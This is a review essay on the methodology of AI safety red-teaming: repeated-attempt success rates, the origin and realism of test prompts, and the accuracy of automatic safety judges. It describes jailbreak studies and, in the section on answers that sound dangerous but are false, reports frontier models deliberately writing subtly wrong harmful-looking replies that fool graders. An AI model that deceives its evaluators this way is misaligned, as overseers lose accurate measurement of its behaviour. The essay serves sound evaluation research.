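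A skilled adversary changes approach after each failure, so a count of identical attempts misses most of the threat. When red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate rose from 11 percent with the strongest existing attack to 81 percent with the new ones, on tasks they hadn't used during development. The time or effort to the first success is more informative for such people. Feng and colleagues can estimate how many attempts it takes to succeed on 95 percent of requests, and in one case predicted 466 when the true number was 484. That still measures repetition, so hours of work or money is probably a better unit for skilled testers. Some of them will run out of time before they succeed, so the share of goals still unachieved after each hour is easier to interpret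 than an average time.

Whether anyone has ever broken a system is a poor basis for comparison, because almost every system fails given enough attempts. In a public competition that Gray Swan organised, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models, and every model failed at least once, according to Dziemian (2026). With an average of about 21,000 attempts per model, even a model with a failure rate of one in 5,000 would almost certainly have failed at some point. The success rate per attempt is therefore more useful for comparing the 13 models.

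### What a report has to state

A reader needs five pieces of information to interpret a rate that involves repeated attempts:

- The number of attempts per goal, and whether the rate is a share of goals or of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend a curve that shows how success grows with the number of attempts, next to the same curve for plain repetition.
- The number of turns in each conversation. A tester who sends ten messages in one conversation has had ten chances to get unsafe output, even if the report counts them as one attempt. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that when one multi-turn method beats another, the reason may simply be a larger search budget.
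- The stopping rule. Suppose that half of all requests succeed every second time and the rest never do, and that the tester makes up to ten attempts but stops at the first success. The easy requests take about two attempts each and the hopeless ones take ten, so only about 8 percent of all attempts succeed, although the one-shot rate is 25 percent.
- The sampling settings, including the temperature and the number of seeds, and whether they match the settings that users get.
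- Whether the tester could adapt, and to what. A person who sees each refusal, or the judge's score, can improve the next attempt.

Researchers often can't work these out later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates.

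## Where do test requests come from, and do synthetic ones measure what they should?

A failure rate depends on the requests as much as on the system. A chatbot will look safe if the tester sends 500 crude requests that any model would refuse, and dangerous if the requests are 500 that worked against last year's models. To estimate how often the chatbot fails in use, the tester needs requests that resemble what people actually ask.

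### Five sources of requests

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot will help someone mislead voters about the date of an election. The simplest approach is to write a request by hand, such as "Write a leaflet that gives the wrong polling date." A careful author can make sure that complying would break the policy, but writing requests by hand is slow, and a few authors will think of only some of the ways people might ask.

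Templates are faster. "Write a [leaflet / text message / radio advert] that gives the wrong [date / place] for the election" produces six requests, and longer lists would produce thousands. The trouble is that a system that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard statistical correction for this. If n requests come in families of m similar ones, the set is worth only about

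effective number of requests = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 500 requests in 20 families of 25, even a modest ρ of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of 147 independent requests. If ρ is 1, only 20 are left.

A language model can write more varied requests. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) describes a test set for which a model wrote 20 malicious instructions per category. The researchers checked these by hand and kept 100. For another set, a model expanded a few hand-written examples into 1,600 requests.

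Red-team transcripts are often more inventive because the attackers adapt to each refusal, but this also makes them hard to reuse. A message that argues with one model's refusal may make no sense to a model that didn't refuse. Collections of jailbreak prompts from the internet become outdated. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* covers one that started with 6,387 prompts from Reddit, Discord and other sites, 666 of which counted as jailbreaks. All of them date from before June 2023, so developers have had years to train against them.

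Testers can also use real conversations. A user who wants the false leaflet might paste in the official notice and write "make it say Thursday", which few test writers would think of. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) uses 254 harmful requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Since current models handle most real requests easily, a developer may pick out the difficult ones, as OpenAI does for its Challenging Prompts. The failure rate on such a set will be higher than in ordinary use. If the developer picks requests because an older model failed on them, comparisons with that model are also unfair. Nearly any new model will do better on the set, including one that fails just as often overall, because the older model failed on every request in it.

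### From AdvBench to AILuminate

AdvBench (2023) gave researchers a shared list of 520 short harmful instructions for comparing models and methods. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) sorted them into 130 requests for computer code and 390 for knowledge, two kinds of request that a policy may well treat differently.

HarmBench (2024) was meant to make tests consistent. Earlier test sets often combined requests from various sources with improvised metrics, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). HarmBench specified the threat, the categories of harm and the scoring procedure, and included a classifier for judging replies. Some of its requests include a realistic background story instead of just a bare command.

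StrongREJECT, also from 2024, was designed for quality rather than size. *AutoRed* (2025) describes StrongREJECT's 313 requests as mostly hand-written and carefully filtered. Testers score each reply from 0 to 1, so a vague answer can score lower than a complete one.

Researchers still use all three sets, but each has only a few hundred requests, which have been public for years. MLCommons, an industry consortium, says version 1.0 of its AILuminate benchmark has 12 categories of hazard and, for each language, 12,000 public requests for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Mattson, 2024) presented its forerunner, which defined 13 categories but had tests for only seven. That version covered typical, malicious and vulnerable users. Each AILuminate test consists of one request and one reply, so the benchmark doesn't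 measure harm that builds up over a conversation.

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran version 1.4, the version in use in October 2026, alongside a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks. For the jailbreak test, they chose 264 starting requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They tried candidates on several systems, then had people check which could be turned into jailbreaks. Because the systems' behaviour influenced the choice, failure rates on these 264 requests may differ from those on a random sample.

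### How to generate a synthetic test set

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that generates test requests and used it for medical advice and self-harm. It has most of the steps common to such pipelines.

The tester starts with a taxonomy, which divides a subject into smaller topics. For example, "elections" might contain "polling information", which contains "dates" and "places". In NodeSyn, a language model drafts the top two levels and experts correct them. Eleven researchers reviewed these levels, three to each entry, and agreed at least 90 percent of the time. They disagreed far more about the third and most detailed level, so Rashid and colleagues trained a separate model on 2,576 expert-written examples to produce it. In a blind review of topics in education and culture, experts rated 88 percent of this model's output as accurate, compared with 60 percent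 for the same model without that training.

Each topic then needs concrete details. *SSP-Bench* (2026) takes them from older test sets and from reports of real AI incidents. NodeSyn has a model search the web for documents about a topic and extract the occupations, social groups and countries they mention. For the medical and self-harm requests, the model was prompted to search for three groups of people likely to have questions about the topic, such as doctors, patients or researchers. Rashid and colleagues warn that the model may still make up some of these details.

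Next, a language model writes the requests. NodeSyn gives it the topic, the type of user, the country and the purpose, and asks for requests in that user's language and with their concerns. *SSP-Bench* tells its model to write something new, phrase it directly and stay under 500 characters, because real users write short requests.

The tester also has to vary the requests, since models tend to repeat themselves. *AutoRed* changes the imagined user's industry, skill and attitude. For WildJailbreak, models rewrote direct requests in a more roundabout style. These rewrites average 142 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 18 for HarmBench's requests, according to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026).

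Filtering out off-topic or harmless requests can shrink a set considerably. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* started with 12,662 requests from one cybersecurity set and had 1,820 left after applying simple rules. Of these, 695 asked for code, which the researchers wanted.

Test sets should also exclude near-duplicates. A program can compare the requests for shared words or similar meaning and keep one from each group of near-duplicates. Rashid and colleagues don't describe such a step, so NodeSyn's sets may contain fewer independent requests than their size suggests.

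Finally, people check the remaining requests. NodeSyn's reviewers found that all the medical requests were relevant to the subject, as were 98 percent of the self-harm requests they looked at. But a relevant request isn't necessarily harmful. For example, a nurse's question about how to support a patient after self-harm is on topic and should get an answer.

### Human-written, generic and structured requests compared

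To test whether the extra structure helps, Rashid and colleagues sent four sets of requests to four leading models. One set came from published human-written data and another from a model given a simple prompt. The other two came from NodeSyn, one using two levels of topics and one using all three. A language model rated the replies. The figures below are averages over the four models.

| Source of the requests | Medical: answered without a disclaimer | Self-harm: reply rated risky or harmful |
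|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Generic synthetic | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| NodeSyn, two levels | 24.9% | 13.8% |
| NodeSyn, three levels | 29.8% | 16.5% |

The same four models therefore appear more than four times as likely to fail on medical questions when tested with one synthetic set rather than another. On self-harm, one model failed on 1.9 percent of the human-written requests and 9.9 percent of the requests from the full NodeSyn pipeline.

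Rashid and colleagues treat a higher failure rate as the sign of a better test set. This makes sense for finding weaknesses that a developer can fix, but less so for estimating how often a model fails, because a set can produce many failures if it is unusually hard or if the definition of failure fits its questions poorly.

The medical results suggest that the definition of failure is part of the explanation. A reply failed if it answered without saying that the chatbot couldn't give medical advice, so a reply that included this warning and then recommended specific doses passed. The generic requests explicitly demanded a diagnosis or treatment, which is when a model is most likely to add a warning. NodeSyn's prompt only required questions to reflect each group's concerns. Many of the failures involved malpractice liability or emergency protocols, and a hospital manager asking about malpractice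 insurance has little need for the warning.

The comparison with human-written requests is also uneven. For the human-written self-harm set, Rashid and colleagues cite a paper on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media posts, which people write for other people rather than for a chatbot. The two NodeSyn sets are easier to compare because both came from the same pipeline. That comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that more detailed topics lead to somewhat more failures.

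Rashid and colleagues also ran three guards on the self-harm requests and replies. On the full NodeSyn set, the guards flagged 0.6, 1.4 and 4.2 percent of the exchanges as unsafe, while the study's own rater had judged between 9.9 and 25.5 percent of the replies risky or harmful, depending on the model. The researchers see this gap as a serious weakness in the guards, which they suspect recognise explicit content well but miss subtler cases. One guard did label 56 percent of NodeSyn's requests safe, compared with 14 percent of the human-written ones.

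But the guards and the rater may have been applying different policies. Under its instructions, the rater could count a reply as risky if it discussed self-harm without pointing the user to help. A guard that only checks for harmful content would presumably allow such a reply, correctly under its own policy. For one model, most failures came from researchers' questions about the severity of injuries and healthcare professionals' questions about social isolation. A factual answer to a researcher might well leave out a helpline number. So the gap probably reflects both missed harm and disagreement about what counts as harm, and the percentages alone don't show how much each contributes.

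### Requests that are not harmful

If a test set contains harmless requests labeled harmful, a system gets a worse score for correctly answering them. Suppose 40 of 160 requests labeled harmful are harmless. A system that answers all 40 and complies with six of the other 120 has a measured acceptance rate of 29 percent, although its true rate is 5 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues suspected this kind of problem in the 160-request set because the requests succeeded so often without any disguise. The set has ten requests for each of 16 categories, based on the usage policies of five large companies. When each request was tried once, undisguised, the success rate ranged from 31 percent on Llama 2 7B to 52 percent on Vicuna 7B. In some categories, including adult content, it was 80 percent or more.

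Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found questions about how adult websites structure their subscriptions and how to use adult dating apps successfully. Answering these would not clearly break any rule. Only one of the political requests was a clear violation, and they often asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it, as in "Can you assist in building an AI system for political lobbying?" A model that says yes and outlines the usual steps has not done any lobbying. Its answer is at best weak evidence of how it would respond to a real request for campaign material.

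A tester can avoid much of this by writing down which rule a compliant answer to each request would break. If nobody can name a rule, the request should be dropped or moved to the set of harmless requests used to measure over-refusal.

### How far do test requests resemble real ones?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare test requests with real ones, and most find clear differences. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted the most common words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench and found that an unusual number make bad intentions almost explicit, such as "step-by-step instructions" or "commit identity theft". It argues that even unskilled criminals rarely write like this. A system that has learned to reject requests containing such phrases would do well on these sets but might still comply with the same requests in ordinary words, so the test would understate its acceptance rate.

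Synthetic sets can have the same weakness if the instructions for writing them are too uniform. For *The Safety Operator* (2026), a model wrote 200 pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The harmful ones are all direct commands of 12 to 14 words, while the harmless ones use ambiguous, educational or narrative wording. A classifier might separate the two groups by style without recognising harm.

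Synthetic requests also differ from real ones in their mix of topics. *PurpCode* (2025) sorted malicious cybersecurity requests into ten categories. Requests from real conversations mostly concerned techniques for breaking into systems, whereas expert-written and synthetic requests were spread fairly evenly. An even spread is useful for checking every category, but it can distort the overall acceptance rate. If a system accepts 2 percent of requests about break-ins and 10 percent in each of the other nine categories, its acceptance rate on an evenly spread set is 9.2 percent. If 70 percent of real malicious requests are about break-ins, its rate in use is 4.4 percent (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10).

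Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. Requests within the test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. However, the real queries came from ordinary use, and harmful requests ought to look different from ordinary ones. Kaur acknowledges that the sets could still be close to what attackers write. More worrying, the two sets overlap and cover only a narrow range of requests, so using both adds less than their combined 920 requests would suggest.

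*SafeSearch* (2025) scored queries for authenticity, representativeness and safety, among other qualities. HarmBench queries mostly scored low because their malicious intent is so explicit, while scores for real WildChat queries varied widely. These scores are weak evidence about realism because a harmful request presumably loses points on safety.

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found no meaningful difference between how models responded to real harmful posts and to synthetic versions of them. Models rewrote 200 harmful posts from the forum 4chan, and an automatic filter still classified 184 of the rewrites as harmful. The posts were material that a user might ask a model to translate or summarise, not requests for help with something harmful. Each synthetic post also started from a real one, so the result suggests that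 a model's rewording does little damage by itself, but not that a model can invent realistic requests from a list of topics.

### Leaked and worn-out requests

A test set is less useful once developers have trained a model on it, because the model may learn to refuse particular sentences without learning to avoid the harm they request. Developers can train on a test set by accident when a public set ends up in data collected from the web. They can also do it deliberately, since some sets, such as WildJailbreak, were meant for safety training as well as testing.

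Keeping requests private helps guard against leakage. With a set like AILuminate, a tester can also compare results on the public and private halves, and a much better score on the public half would suggest leakage. For public sets, Kaur recommends also reporting results on reworded requests and on types of attack that the developer hasn't seen. Newly generated requests are another solution if they are really new, but a pipeline that draws on old test sets may reuse topics and phrasing familiar to a model that has trained on those sets.

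Even without leakage, a test set can become saturated. Nearly every system then gets an almost perfect score, so its scores are no longer useful for comparing them. Kaur calculates that a system that fails once in a thousand requests has a 59 percent chance of handling 520 requests, the size of AdvBench, without a failure. For a system that fails a tenth as often, the chance is 95 percent, so a perfect score can't reliably distinguish the two.

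AILuminate isn't saturated by its own standard, since no system earned the top grade, "Excellent", on version 1.0. That grade requires fewer than one rule-breaking reply per thousand, according to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which also reports the version 1.0 result. Several leading models did receive "Good" or "Very Good", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These lower grades are relative to a reference system. "Very Good" means less than half as many rule-breaking replies as that system, so the grade depends partly on how safe the reference is.

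### Test sets that don't run

Most test sets come with software that sends the requests and scores the replies. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, tried to run the software for 31 safety benchmarks from the two years after ChatGPT's release. The benchmarks covered jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). Only 12 of the 31 (39 percent) ran without changes. Seven had no public code, so the share was 50 percent among the 24 that did. The most common obstacles were incompatible versions of other software and file paths that existed only on the original researchers' computers.

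These faults can affect the rates. If research groups each repair the code in their own way, they may report results for the same benchmark after running slightly different tests. Chu and colleagues also found that researchers cite benchmarks with working code and well-known authors more often, but not those with better-written code, so a popular test set may not be carefully built.

### Why testers use synthetic requests anyway

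Synthetic requests are often the only practical choice. Real conversations contain private information, so companies can rarely share them. Some of the most serious requests are also so rare that even a large sample of conversations may include only a few. A tester can generate hundreds of synthetic requests about a rare danger and replace them when they leak.

Synthetic requests also give a tester more control. To find out whether a chatbot treats a nurse differently from a teenager, for example, a tester can generate the same question from both and leave everything else unchanged. NodeSyn records the topic, country and type of user for every request, so a developer can trace failures to particular combinations. Rashid and colleagues point out that synthetic data spares people work that can be distressing, such as writing hundreds of realistic messages about suicide. Synthetic data is also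 cheap enough for charities and independent auditors that could not pay for a large hand-written set.

To estimate the acceptance rate in real use, a tester can measure the rate in each category with synthetic requests and weight the categories by their share of real harmful requests, as in the break-in example. An operator could publish those shares without revealing any conversations. The weights correct the mix of topics but not unrealistic wording within a topic. To check the wording, testers would need real examples for comparison. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks on chatbots and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

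## How reliably can a judge tell that an output is unsafe?

After sending the requests, a tester has to decide which replies are unsafe. Sending 500 requests 50 times each produces 25,000 replies, more than most teams can read. Testers therefore usually rely on an automatic judge and have people check at most a sample. Any mistakes the judge makes affect the measured rate of unsafe replies.

### Four kinds of judge

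The simplest judge searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot help" and counts every reply without one as harmful. This takes very little computation and always gives the same result, which is why *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) used a list of 30 phrases as its main judge for about 215,000 replies. But a phrase list only detects refusals. It counts a refusal in unusual words as harmful, and does the same for a reply that only repeats "Sure!". If the list includes the word "cannot", it also counts a finished leaflet with a false polling date as safe when the leaflet mentions voters who cannot attend in person.

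Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that most relied on keywords to judge replies. They then measured how often different judges counted recognisably failed replies as successful jailbreaks. A list of refusal phrases made this error on 74 percent of garbled replies and 88 percent of replies that merely reworded the request. These figures are approximate, because a language model picked out the failed replies and a few did contain something harmful.

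A trained classifier takes more compute to run but responds to what the output says. Some testers have used classifiers built to detect toxic language, but Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, considers them a poor fit. Such a classifier may flag a rude refusal and miss a polite letter that gives a false polling date. HarmBench's classifier instead checks whether a reply carries out the particular request.

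The third option is to give a general-purpose language model the request, the reply and a rubric (written grading instructions). The tester can adapt this judge to a new policy by rewriting the rubric. Under StrongREJECT's rubric, the judge first checks whether the model refused, then rates how specific and convincing the reply is. Results depend on the instructions. When Huang and colleagues had the same language model grade the replies that merely reworded the request, it wrongly flagged 17 percent of them with StrongREJECT's rubric and 64 percent with HarmBench's instructions. A careless prompt can even reduce the judge to detecting refusals, which a phrase list does more cheaply. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), the share of replies to harmful requests that a yes-or-no judge called successful was always within one percentage point of the share that weren't refusals.

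Prompted judges can also make one kind of error far more often than the other. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared several judges on human rights questions. One missed 14 to 20 violations for every reply it wrongly flagged, while another flagged too many replies. Giving the first judge a few worked examples reduced its ratio to about five to one. One judge's safety filter also blocked it from grading some replies, and these were disproportionately the bad ones. A tester who drops ungraded replies will therefore measure too low a rate of unsafe output.

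People are the most expensive judges. They can follow irony and context, but they are slow, may find the material distressing, and often lack the expertise to know whether technical instructions would work. They also make some of the same mistakes as software. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), two people labeled 80 replies in which harmless framing surrounded harmful text. They disagreed on five, all of which were harmful. In two of those cases, a polite refusal at the start had misled the person who labeled the reply harmless.

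### One set of replies, four different rates

Gao also ran four automatic judges on 596 replies that three people had labeled. By majority vote, the three people labeled about 45 percent of the replies harmful. The last column below is calculated from Gao's other figures.

| Judge | Flagged replies that were harmful | Harmful replies that the judge flagged | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% |
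| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 81% | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a rubric | 94% | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a rubric | 89% | 6% | 3% |

The first column of figures is the judge's precision, and the second is its true positive rate. Qwen2.5-3B was nearly always right when it flagged an output as unsafe, but it missed so many unsafe outputs that a system producing them 45 percent of the time would appear almost safe.

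The comparison favours the classifier, because the replies come from the set that HarmBench's developers used to validate it. The other three judges are small models given a short rubric that Gao didn't tune. Their results show that a tester can't assume a model judges safety reliably just because it can read the replies, but they don't show that prompted judges are bad in general.

A biased judge does more damage when its error rate differs across the answers it grades. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested whether AI agents become less safe when they can draw on memories of earlier tasks. It used Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the judge and had a person check 855 pairs of answers. Without memory, the person found 83 unsafe answers and the judge flagged 114. With memory, the person found 177 and the judge flagged 287. Memory therefore raised the unsafe rate by about 11 percentage points according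 to the person and 20 according to the judge. The judge's estimate was nearly twice as large because it wrongly flagged more of the answers that used memory.

### Answers that sound dangerous but are false

A reply can be detailed and confident but useless, sometimes because the model doesn't know the answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) found that some leading models also respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains deliberate, subtle errors, which the paper calls strategic dishonesty. More capable models wrote more convincing false answers, but the tendency to write them varied unpredictably, even between models of the same family, and the paper found no clear cause for it.

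These fakes fooled every judge Panfilov and colleagues tested that read only the output. A system that protects the public by giving false recipes would therefore appear to have a high rate of unsafe completions. The researchers could reliably detect the dishonesty with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. Outside testers usually can't use probes on commercial models because they can't access the models' internals.

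A judge can also check the facts in an answer. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 154 deliberately dishonest model answers from Panfilov and colleagues' data. An ordinary language-model judge counted 58 percent of them as successful jailbreaks, and StrongREJECT's rubric counted 96 percent. Letting the ordinary judge search the web made almost no difference. The paper's own method splits an answer into steps, looks up each one and checks whether the order would work. It counted 42 percent as successful, or 18 percent with a different judge model and search service.

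The right figure is unclear. Wu and colleagues didn't verify that each answer was false, so some of the 154 may contain correct instructions that the model failed to sabotage. The result also seems to depend heavily on which model does the checking, given the gap between 42 and 18 percent. Checking costs about $200 per thousand replies, which is a lot for a test with hundreds of attempts per request.

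Whether a fake answer should count as unsafe is a matter of policy. If the aim is to measure practical help to criminals, a recipe that doesn't work should probably count as safe. But Wu and colleagues accept that for some subjects, such as biological weapons, a model should refuse even if its answer would have been wrong. Fact-checking is also the wrong way to judge whether disinformation is safe, since the false polling date is what makes the leaflet harmful.

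### The coin-flip result

The most pessimistic study of judges is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026). They argue that developers validate judges on ordinary replies, then use them on the strange output that models produce under attack. To test this, they sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and two versions of Gemma 3, using five methods that ranged from repeating the plain request to automated searches for wordings that succeed. One method made up to 10,000 attempts per request.

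A version of StrongREJECT that its developers had trained for scoring then screened all the replies, and people labeled only those it flagged. The researchers labeled 2,370 replies and had another 4,272 labeled through a labeling company, for a total of 6,642 (their introduction gives 6,442, which doesn't match this sum). Labelers rated each reply from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

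Of the 6,642 replies that StrongREJECT flagged in this collection, 1,437 were rated harmful and 5,205 harmless, so it was wrong about 78 percent of them. The paper swaps the percentages for these two counts.

Schwinn and colleagues then selected 2,746 of the labeled replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and method. They gave these to four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than a coin flip. The paper reports it as 57 percent in one place and 53 percent in another.

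Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45 percent of the time on replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent on those from the larger Gemma. Moving the threshold for flagging a reply didn't solve the problem. JailJudge scored a harmful reply from the Llama model higher than a harmless one only 48 to 64 percent of the time, depending on the method.

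### False alarms over thousands of attempts

These errors matter most for any-of-K rates, because a single false alarm counts the request as broken. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, and its errors are independent. That judge is excellent for single replies, but with 1,000 harmless replies to the same request, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is practically certain. The measured rate then rises with K even if the system never produces anything harmful.

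Schwinn and colleagues found that correcting for the judge's errors could change which attack looked best. In the comparison they highlight, the method that sampled a large number of replies had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after they multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision on that method's replies. Much of its apparent success came from replies that the judge mislabeled as unsafe, because sampling more replies gave the judge more chances to make that mistake.

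Multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision corrects it only roughly. If the judge flags five replies to one request, the attack worked if even one of them is harmful, so the true rate may be higher than the corrected one. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. For the sampling method, a single flagged reply was weak evidence that the model had produced unsafe output.

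### Which outputs does the coin flip describe?

The way Schwinn and colleagues chose the replies explains part of the result. StrongREJECT had flagged every reply in the set, so a judge that always agreed with it would flag all 2,746 and be right about exactly half, even if it were right about nearly every ordinary reply. Any judge that resembles StrongREJECT will also tend to score closer to 50 percent on this set.

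The set also leaves out the easy cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies are plain refusals, and a judge correctly labels 99 percent of those and 55 percent of the other 100. Its overall accuracy would be about 95 percent.

The study provides little evidence about missed harm. People saw only replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, so their labels can't be used to count the dangerous replies it missed. The four judges also date from 2024 or earlier, and today's general-purpose models may do better. Some of the judges' disagreement with people probably comes from different definitions of harm. The labelers rated whether the model had tried to comply, so they could count computer code that wouldn't run as harmful. A judge that looks for usable help would be scored as wrong in such cases.

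The result matters for researchers who generate thousands of replies and report the flagged ones. They are making the same selection as Schwinn and colleagues, and should expect many of the flags to be false. But the result doesn't mean that judges are guessing when they grade an ordinary test with one reply per request.

### Why other studies find accurate judges

GuidedBench reached a much more favourable conclusion. Huang and colleagues wrote a guideline for each of 200 harmful questions, listing the specific things and actions that a useful answer would have to contain, with an average of 4.3 items per question. A guideline for the polling leaflet might require the answer to name a real election and give a wrong date for it. The judge then only has to check whether each item is present, not decide how harmful the reply is.

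Two experts independently labeled 700 replies drawn at random from about 32,000, and they agreed on 93.4 percent of them. Three language models agreed with the first expert on 92 to 97 percent and with the second on 89 to 95 percent. The models therefore agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

Both studies can be right because Huang and colleagues sampled from all replies, including obvious failures, whereas Schwinn and colleagues kept only those that a judge had already flagged. Huang and colleagues' detailed guidelines also removed much of the room for interpretation. When different judge models scored the same replies, their scores varied at least 76 percent less with these guidelines than with other rubrics.

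The agreement figures still overstate reliability somewhat, because they don't correct for chance. If 15 percent of the replies were harmful, two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree on about 75 percent of them. The guidelines also changed what the rate measures. Huang and colleagues' score is the average share of guideline items that a reply contains. If every reply contained one item out of three, the score would be 33 percent, while an ordinary attack success rate might be 100 percent. The score of about 30 percent that they report for the best attack is therefore not directly comparable with the rates of over 90 percent that earlier studies claimed for some methods.

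Mu's comparison suggests that judges can also handle difficult replies. It covered six judges and two human-labeled sets, one of which excluded refusals. In that set, people had labeled 22 percent of the 330 replies as successful jailbreaks, the same share as in Schwinn and colleagues' collection. A judge that labeled every reply a failed jailbreak would therefore have been 78 percent accurate. StrongREJECT's rubric, run on a recent model, reached 93 percent, and JADES, a judge that breaks each request into smaller questions, reached 95 percent.

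So a lack of easy refusals can't fully explain the near-chance result. The replies in Mu's set also came from GPT-4o mini rather than small open models, and they weren't selected based on a judge's mistakes. The choice of judge mattered too. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 86 percent of the replies correctly, but only 65 percent of those it flagged were successful jailbreaks.

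*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared a panel of three automatic judges with human red-teamers on 600 jailbreak attempts, most of them against two models that often complied. The panel agreed with the red-teamers' labels on 89 percent of the attempts. The team then relabeled every disagreement blind. The red-teamers were not experts in biology or chemistry, so their labels are better evidence of whether a model complied than of whether its instructions would work.

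### Disagreement by criterion and type of harm

Judges also recognise some kinds of harm much more easily than others. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six language models the same replies from GPT-4o mini and asked six yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it was a refusal, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, included warnings and took account of the user's culture. One group of 300 requests asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Another 56 requests concerned violence, self-harm and crime.

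The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For the English replies about violence and crime, alpha was 0.90 on whether the model had refused and 0.60 on whether the reply was safe. For advice and decisions, alpha on safety was −0.04, even though pairs of judges gave the same verdict 74 percent of the time.

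Judges can agree often even when their verdicts don't show which replies are worse than others. If five judges call every reply safe and a sixth calls every reply unsafe, two thirds of all pairs of judges agree. Something similar happened here. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges mostly accepted it. This is a disagreement about policy, so a more accurate judge wouldn't resolve it.

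Other disagreements were plain inconsistency. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one English reply safe and its Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, although the English version lacked them too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that this judge was better at detecting what a reply contained than what it left out. That weakness is a problem for any policy that requires replies to include a disclaimer or a helpline number.

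The contrast between the two groups is probably exaggerated. GPT-4o mini refused most of the violent requests or gave a standard disclaimer, and refusals are easy for judges to recognise. The judges might have disagreed more if it had written detailed answers. The study also has no human labels to show which judge is right when they disagree.

### Why agreement among judges is not enough

Many testers use several judges and take a majority vote. This helps if the judges make unrelated mistakes. If three such judges are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. But if all three have learned to treat confident, step-by-step text as harmful, they will all misjudge harmless text written that way, and the vote won't correct the error.

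Schwinn and colleagues found signs of such shared errors. For some requests, their four judges agreed almost unanimously but consistently contradicted the human labels. When three judges misjudged a reply, the fourth did far worse than usual, in one case getting only 17 percent right. Human labeling errors may explain part of this. A check of 90 labeling assignments found 95 percent agreement on whether replies were harmful. If 5 percent of the labels were wrong, about 137 of the 2,746 replies would be mislabeled, and many of those would look like cases that every judge got wrong.

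Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because judges that contradict each other can't all be right. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges scored about 280,000 replies from fifteen benchmarks, not all of which were about safety, and were unanimous on only 22 percent. If each judge had picked yes or no at random with equal probability, they would have been unanimous on about 25 percent. The study still uses the majority verdict for its main results, but three yes-or-no answers always produce a majority, even when they are random.

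### What human labels can settle

Studies of judges treat human labels as the correct answers, but people also disagree. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two researchers labeled 240 replies, many of them chosen because automatic judges had disagreed on them. After the researchers discussed their differences, 132 replies were labeled clearly safe or clearly harmful, and the other 108 were ambiguous or gave partial help. GPT-4o and Llama Guard each matched the human label on about 77 percent of the clear replies. Leaving out the ambiguous replies from the start would have made the task look better defined than it is.

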